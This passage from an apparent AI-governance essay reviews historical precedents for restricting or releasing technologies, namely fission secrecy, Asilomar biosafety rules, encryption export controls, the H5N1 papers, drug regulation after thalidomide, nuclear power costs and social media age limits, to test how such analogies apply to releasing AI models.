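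The trouble was boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples after correction. The Americans succeeded largely because they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for making steel.

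Fermi's secret figure was also less revealing than it seems. It was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.2, but Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it through errors that happened to cancel out. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had already predicted 3.0 in 1939. A published American figure would have given the Germans a reason to suspect impurities, but Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the same type of graphite by April 1941 without that help. The German Army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities and judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

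Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also consider heavy water the right choice for Germany. Their chronology is puzzling, because they date the decision to May 1940 but say it rested on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. If the May date is right, Fermi's result could have influenced the decision only if it had been published almost immediately.

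The newer research weakens Weart's claim considerably without ruling it out. An encouraging American result might have led the German Army to look harder for pure graphite in 1940. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year, but the first American reactor used more than 350 tonnes of graphite.

Germany had other reasons not to build a bomb. The historian Mark Walker writes that the army decided the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how hard the scientists tried, and argue that a German bomb programme never started. They point out that German physicists read McMillan and Abelson's paper in June 1940 and could have worked out from it that a reactor would make bomb material. That was the one important paper to escape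 the American censors, and it did not lead to a German bomb, which is a reason to doubt that the graphite figure would have.

The secrecy may have helped to alert the Soviet Union. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in the New York Review of Books, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He inferred that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. It is unclear whether his letter made any difference.

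The Soviet government had better sources anyway. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway explains that a spy gave it a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible. Two Soviet physicists had also estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, using a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether to.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause followed by graded rules

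Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, learned that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might cause it in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg dismissed the objection at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later.

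*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter published in July 1974 in which Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy. Berg and his colleagues did not ask anyone to stop publishing. The basic methods were already in print, and a skilled laboratory that ignored the request would have faced no legal penalty.

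The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. It set out four levels of containment:

- Minimal risk, for experiments whose hazards scientists could assess accurately and expected to be small. Staff wore laboratory coats, did not eat or smoke, and disinfected contaminated material promptly.
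- Low risk, for new kinds of organism that seemed unlikely to cause more disease or ecological harm than their parents. Staff stopped pipetting by mouth and used safety cabinets for work that produced a fine spray.
- Moderate risk, for experiments that might create a significant threat to health or the environment. Laboratories kept the air pressure low so that air flowed inwards, and used organisms with a reduced ability to multiply outside.
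- High risk, for potentially severe threats. Laboratories added air locks, showers and treatment of outgoing air and waste, and tested rigorously that the organisms could not spread.

Using weakened organisms was the most original part of the plan. If a bacterium cannot survive outside the laboratory, an accidental release matters much less. Participants expected such strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely.

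The statement still called for scientists to defer some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of organisms that could make harmful products. For everything else, the level of precaution could change with the evidence. For example, DNA from mammals and birds was initially classed as moderate risk because it might contain a hidden virus, while purified DNA with a known, non-toxic function needed only low-risk precautions.

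The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued recombinant DNA guidelines in 1976 that bound the researchers it funded. Britain wrote its own. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how one European scientific body compared the two systems and left each country to choose, while another recommended the British version. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the NIH's advisory committee was in some ways winding down, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

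The guidelines delayed some useful work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in Britain. Genentech built the gene chemically, a method the guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

Recombinant DNA research may have a good safety record because containment prevented accidents, or because most of the organisms were never very dangerous. No known epidemic followed as the precautions were relaxed, which gives some support to the second explanation. That doesn't make the original caution a mistake. The participants said in 1975 that they knew too little to estimate the risks and that many hazards might turn out to be smaller than they feared.

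### What the scientists left off the Asilomar agenda

The people who planned Asilomar also decided what counted as a risk. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where young Europeans debated Berg's proposed experiments. They wanted to discuss ethics and the control of human behaviour, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. By the time of Asilomar in 1975, health hazards had become the main subject, and the conference statement dealt with accidents and containment.

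Asilomar did not address deliberate misuse. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at the meeting, and Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of that threat. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly building a weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

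The public also worried about more than the agenda covered. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that many people saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings, although the researchers had different aims. Some people outside the profession soon insisted on a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards.

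A narrow agenda helped because the participants understood laboratory hazards and had only four days to agree. But many of them wanted to resume their experiments, so they had an interest in treating the problem as one that better laboratories could solve.

### Encryption: weak products for foreign customers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to try them all.

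In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but exporting it required a licence from the State Department because officials wanted intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign communications. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered one version of its web browser for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

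Export controls did little to stop the spread of software that people could copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

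The State Department made the same distinction when the engineer Philip Karn asked about the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. It allowed him to export the book, including its printed code, but not a disk containing the same code.

Forty-bit keys were already too weak for valuable secrets. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

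Opponents also challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that needing a licence to publish it violated his freedom of speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is protected speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court found in April 2000 that the constitution protects source code, but neither it nor the Supreme Court ever decided whether the controls were lawful.

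The government had been relaxing its export controls in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review. It continued to restrict exports to countries under embargo.

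By then foreign customers had many alternatives to American encryption products. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies therefore lost sales to competitors whose products the controls could not restrict.

### The weak ciphers that remained in 2015

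A browser and a website agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. In the 1990s, programmers added "export-grade" methods so their products could communicate with the weaker versions sold abroad. Many left these methods in place after 2000, when hardly anyone needed them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and website into using an old 512-bit export key. Keys of this type need to be longer than other kinds because there are much faster ways to break them than trying every value. Breaking the key took some hours and about $100 of rented computing power, and the attacker could then read or alter the traffic.

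A related attack, Logjam, followed in May. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 82% of the vulnerable web servers relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, they could break a connection in about a minute. The attack exposed connections to about 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption, including those made by Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken.

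The export controls were one cause of FREAK, since the old methods would probably not have existed without them. But programmers had fifteen years to remove those methods, and FREAK also depended on mistakes in browser software.

The effect of the controls is harder to judge. They may have slowed the adoption of strong encryption as a standard feature and kept many foreign messages readable for several years, but most of the evidence is in secret archives. A committee of the US National Research Council, 13 of whose 16 members received classified briefings, concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them.

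In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) is wary of using encryption as a model for governing AI. Vermeer considers information much harder to govern than physical goods, and thinks the approach to genetic engineering may suit AI that is easy to obtain but very risky.

### H5N1: two papers on airborne bird flu

By early 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded research groups had investigated whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. They used ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do.

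Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could travel between neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined a modified H5N1 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings of the H5N1 studies without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government relayed this request to the journals. Neither it nor the board could force them to comply, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists with a legitimate need.

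On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. They thought knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in birds, and saw no practical way to share the details with only selected people.

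The board considered revised versions of both papers at the end of March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that the meeting's organisers had favoured speakers who wanted publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence for it.

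The request therefore delayed publication of the details by about five or six months. Some scientists already knew of the work, because Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts. A well-equipped flu laboratory could also have tried passing the virus between ferrets without knowing which mutations Fouchier had found. Leaving out the mutations would have been a bigger obstacle for people who could make a virus from a known sequence but could not run a long series of animal experiments.

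Scientists still disagree about the value of the work. Supporters say the published mutations help them judge which viruses in nature need watching. Critics such as Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argue that safer research could provide most of the benefit, and that an accidental release could start a pandemic. If the critics are right, withholding the papers could have removed only part of the danger, because the viruses already existed in two laboratories.

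Later US restrictions applied to the experiments themselves. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

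On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this type in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy. Like the earlier pauses, the suspension applied only to federally funded work, and no equivalent rule covered privately funded laboratories.

### The four cases side by side

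| Question | Fission | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people hold back? | Research papers | Some experiments | Exports of strong products | Details in two papers, then experiments |
| Who restricted it? | Physicists and journal editors | Biologists, then funding bodies | US government | Journals at the US government's request, and researchers |
| How long did it last? | 1940 to about 1946 | Seven months, then rules that loosened over years | Until 2000 for most products | Five or six months for the papers, a year for the experiments |
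| Who could get it anyway? | Rival physicists, by their own work or through spies | Any skilled laboratory willing to ignore the request | Anyone who found PGP or a foreign product | Colleagues who had seen drafts, and perhaps skilled flu laboratories |
| What did it cost? | Delayed credit and research | Slower work, including on insulin | Lost sales and weak ciphers that outlived the rules | A year's research and later warning for health officials |
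| What do people dispute? | Whether secrecy misled Germany | Whether the agenda was too narrow | How much intelligence the controls preserved | Whether the experiments were worth the risk |

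## Precedents where products were approved late, early or without review: drugs, nuclear power and social media

Nobody can count the people whom the physicists' secrecy of 1940 saved or harmed. Records are better for products on sale, because hospitals, power companies and statistics offices count patients, deaths and units sold. Researchers can use those records to look for both kinds of regulatory mistake: approving a harmful product and keeping out a useful one.

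### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it over the counter as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960, Grünenthal's American partner, Richardson-Merrell, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it in the United States. By then the drug was available in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

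The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. Science History Institute's *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions* explains that a new drug was approved automatically unless FDA staff acted within 60 days. Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time, but she never formally rejected thalidomide. Reports of nerve damage in adults worried her first, and she then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects.

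Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies but only 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The United States had about three times as many people as West Germany, so the difference in rates was even larger. Some American women received the drug because the company had given doctors more than two million tablets to try on patients while it waited for approval.

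This is unusually good evidence that a delay prevented harm, because the same drug was on sale in one rich country and not in another. But Kelsey had not foreseen the birth defects. Her delay worked because people elsewhere were already taking thalidomide, and their children's injuries revealed the danger while most Americans waited. If every country had waited, the delay would not have revealed the danger.

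### The 1962 law and Peltzman's estimate of its cost

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but was unsafe. US law had already required evidence of safety since 1938.

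Companies introduced fewer new drugs afterwards. The average fell from 42 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962 to 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether patients had gained or lost.

Peltzman measured a drug's benefit by its consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. The law would have saved buyers money if it had kept useless drugs off the market, but they would have lost the surplus from any good drugs it also kept out. Peltzman combined this analysis with experts' ratings of drugs and found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, with a net effect like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, adds that the share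 of ineffective drugs had not fallen, and puts the cost of preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

This estimate's weakest assumption is that the law caused the drop after 1962. Companies may have already developed the easiest drugs, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious everywhere. Britain offers a rough check, because its companies drew on the same science but didn't have to prove efficacy in the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and that other causes accounted for a similar share of the decline. But Britain had also tightened its safety checks, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of regulation.

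Consumer surplus is also a questionable measure for medicines. Many illnesses get better without treatment, so patients and doctors can keep paying for a drug that does nothing. Peltzman used the experts' ratings partly to address this, but experts before 1962 often had no good trials to rely on. It is also hard to tell from a few years without a disaster how many disasters the law prevented, because one drug like thalidomide could outweigh many years of savings.

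By the mid-1970s, critics were complaining of a "drug lag". An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, reports that developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good. Besides the comparison before and after 1962, it compares the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, which doctors may prescribe them for even though the FDA has never reviewed those uses. The off-label market shows that medicine can function without official proof of efficacy for every use. It is weaker evidence for abolishing review altogether, because every drug in that market has already passed a safety review for another use.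 International comparisons can also support either side, since thalidomide was one of the drugs that Europeans got first.

### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from approving a good drug late. The children injured by thalidomide could be identified, and the cause of their injuries was known. Suppose, however, that a new heart drug would prevent 5,000 of the 100,000 deaths expected in a year. If approval comes a year late, 5,000 people die who could have lived, but no doctor can say which of the 100,000 they were, so their families don't know they have reason to complain.

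Officials who approve a harmful drug therefore face hearings and ruined careers, while officials who delay a good one usually face nothing. Suppose a drug will either save 1,000 lives or kill 1,000 people. If officials count all deaths equally, they should approve it when it is more than 50% likely to save lives. If they give a death from an approved drug nine times as much weight as a death from delay, they will wait until the chance reaches 90%. They would then reject a drug with an 85% chance of saving lives, although approving it would save 700 lives on average.

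The company selling the drug has the opposite incentive, because it earns nothing from the drug until it is approved. An AI developer deciding whether to release its own model has both incentives. It earns money from a release and will be blamed for a visible attack that uses the model, but hardly anyone will blame it for an attack that an earlier release would have prevented.

The imbalance can change. During the AIDS epidemic, patients knew they needed drugs that had not been approved, and in October 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. Once the people waiting had organised, the victims of delay were visible too, and the agency began to change its procedures.

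### Vioxx and the limits of testing before approval

Drug companies test new drugs in stages, moving to a larger group of people only after the previous stage has gone well enough. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen volunteers and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 up to a few thousand.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a single case. A small increase in a common illness can be even harder to detect. If ten people in a group of 1,000 would have had heart attacks anyway and the drug causes five more, the increase could easily be mistaken for chance.

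Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, caused harm of this second kind. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

In 2004, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that September. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

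The number is so high because millions of people were taking the drug. A longer trial before approval might have revealed the risk, but it would also have delayed every safe drug held to the same standard. A less burdensome remedy would have been to respond to the 2000 warning by immediately starting a placebo-controlled trial of heart risk and limiting prescriptions until the results arrived.

### Accelerated approval and emergency authorisation

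In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious illnesses. A company can start selling a drug based on an early sign that it probably works, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. Patients get the drug sooner, but with less certainty that it will help them.

Accelerated approval depends on someone enforcing the requirement to confirm a drug's benefit after it is approved. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023. Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could end their sales. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval.

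The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a regulator can save without skipping the main test. The FDA authorised the first one in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Manufacturers overlapped the trial phases and began production before they had results, but still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people. The following April, US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses, a problem too rare for any trial of a realistic size to have found.

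Each of these compromises relies on being able to stop, as a developer can with a hosted model but not with open weights.

### Nuclear power: accidents, rules and costs

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the public reaction was strong. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* recounts that Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and that the United States did not commit to a new reactor for nearly three decades. The much worse accident at Chernobyl followed in 1986.

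Nuclear construction in the United States was already becoming much more expensive. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by the think tank IFP. IFP attributes much of the increase to changing regulation. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

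Many new rules applied to plants that were already half built. Crews had to remove finished work, which disrupted the work around it. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 because of overcrowding or coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 redoing work.

Some of the rules corrected serious oversights. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California. A meltdown happened after relatively few years of reactor operation, although engineers had thought one extremely unlikely.

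Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, attribute more of the rise in costs to construction practice. Costs rose for all four standard reactor designs they studied, although they had expected builders to get cheaper with practice, and in three of the designs the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

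The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. The time a supervisor spends waiting for a revised drawing counts as an indirect cost, but the drawing may have changed because of a new rule, a design mistake or both. According to IFP, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase. That figure is a minimum, so regulation could be the largest single cause or a minor one.

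Cheap natural gas explains a later part of the decline. Eash-Gates and colleagues describe how gas and falling prices for renewable power put working reactors at risk of early closure in the 2010s. That was too late to explain why American companies stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, when growth in electricity demand was slowing and costs were already rising. Regulation is part of the reason more plants weren't built, but nobody has shown that lighter rules alone would have been enough.

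### Counting deaths from nuclear power and coal

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03.

The nuclear figure is the sum of 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants produced from 1965 to 2021. Both death tolls are open to argument. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation and its aftermath, so they were partly caused by the response to the accident. Estimates for Chernobyl that include future cancers are much higher, and the World Health Organization has suggested up to about 9,000.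 Using that number would raise the rate to about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is still around 200 times lower than coal's.

The coal figure is probably too low for the world as a whole. It comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls. The global rate could be four to nine times higher, according to Our World in Data.

At the European rate, a large reactor that replaces coal prevents nearly 200 deaths a year. A regulator may prevent a disaster by blocking an unsafe reactor, but blocking a safe one can cause many deaths if coal is used instead. The harm is much smaller if the alternative is wind, solar power or using less electricity.

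### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors soon after Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effects.

The researchers trained a machine learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, prices and power station output. Keeping everything else the same, the model predicted how much each power station would produce with the closed reactors still running and without them. The difference between the two predictions was the estimated effect of the phase-out. Comparing pollution before and after 2011 would not have isolated that effect, because Germany was also building wind and solar power and fuel prices were changing.

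On average, the phase-out removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard-coal power stations produced 28.5 more, gas-fired stations produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Using each station's emissions and existing estimates of the health damage from pollution in Europe, the researchers calculated that the phase-out caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total annual cost at about $12 billion, most of it from those deaths.

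As a check, they repeated the health calculation using measurements from air pollution monitors near the power stations. This put the damage from early deaths at $4.3 billion a year, compared with $8.7 billion by the first method. A lower figure is unsurprising, because the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a station and included fewer pollutants. Still, the twofold gap is a reason to treat 1,100 as a rough estimate.

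The estimated annual cost falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion if the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more renewable power than it otherwise would have. It falls to $6.4 billion if a much lower value is placed on each life. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), the later published version of the study, with data up to 2019, put the cost at €3–8 billion a year.

Jarvis and colleagues valued the reduced risk of accidents and the savings on nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year. They calculated that a cost of $12 billion a year would be justified only if the chance of a German accident as expensive as Fukushima were at least about one in three over 21 years. The lower published costs would reduce that break-even chance but still leave it far above the usual estimates of the risk.

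A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a nuclear accident is easy to picture and to trace to one reactor, while pollution slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people. Doctors cannot trace a particular death to a particular source of pollution. Voters can therefore make the same mistake as drug regulators, even when they breathe the polluted air themselves.

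### Social media: adoption first, evidence later

When Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, it didn't have to show any regulator that it was safe or useful. Neither did other platforms. By the time researchers began seriously studying whether social media harmed adolescents, almost no teenagers had grown up without it, so researchers had no good comparison group.

Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents' mental health. Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing.

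With a figure that small, screens are unlikely to be the main reason some teenagers are unhappier than others. But it doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority, and it covers many kinds of technology besides social media. Surveys of individuals also miss effects on whole groups. If a school's social life moves online, a pupil without an account may suffer too, and the difference between users and non-users will then understate the harm.

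Some of the best causal evidence on social media and mental health comes from Facebook's first years, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that had Facebook with those still waiting, and found that its arrival made students' mental health worse. Their subjects were college students using a much simpler website, so the size of the effect may differ for a 13-year-old today. Facebook had carried out a staged release without meaning to, but nobody used the time between stages to look for harm, and this analysis appeared about sixteen years later.

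### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties.

The first official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compared surveys taken just before the rule began with a follow-up of about 1,000 parents and children about three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Among those who still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 37.1% had given their age as 16 or over.

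Independent researchers found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents, which found that more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms. Different definitions explain part of the gap between the two results, because children can watch YouTube without an account or borrow somebody else's.

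Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been spare, abandoned or quickly replaced. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media.

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This provides almost no evidence either way on whether social media is harmful, because so few of them had given it up. Even if losing an account made a child much happier, a ten-percentage-point fall in account ownership would raise average wellbeing by only a tenth of that improvement.

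Habits showed some early signs of changing. The share of children who felt that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, which could make it easier for others to leave. But use of Pinterest, which the rule does not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media also rose, from 23.3% to 33.3%. If children are hiding their use, the rule may have made it harder for parents to help when something goes wrong.

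Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, described the task as "unwinding 20 years of social media entrenchment" in a blog post quoted in Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. She expects the effects to emerge over generations, which may be right but makes the policy hard to prove wrong. The evaluation will continue until late 2027 and has a survey from before the rule began. Its main difficulty is that the rule took effect across the country on one day, so there is no similar group of Australian children to show what would have happened without it.

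## Testing whether a comparison with another technology holds

Someone who wants to withhold a model can cite thalidomide, and someone who wants to release it can cite the deaths that followed Germany's reactor closures. Both precedents are real, so citing one doesn't settle whether to release the model. Either comparison holds only if whatever made caution succeed with thalidomide, or backfire with the reactors, is also present in the decision about the model.

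Analogies help identify what to look for. The history of fission points to the risk that rivals will notice when scientists stop publishing. Drug trials suggest testing on progressively larger groups, and export-grade ciphers raise the question of whether a deliberately weakened product will stay in use after the rule that led to it has ended. But an analogy can't show by itself that a policy will work, because the two technologies may differ in the respect the policy depends on.

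### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

People who write about AI governance compare AI with nuclear technology especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists. Works had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear field and make recommendations. Hatz excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory.

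The works address four problem areas:

- Early development, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control. Researchers disagree here about secrecy. One found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, while another concluded from Soviet spying that AI developers can't count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work.
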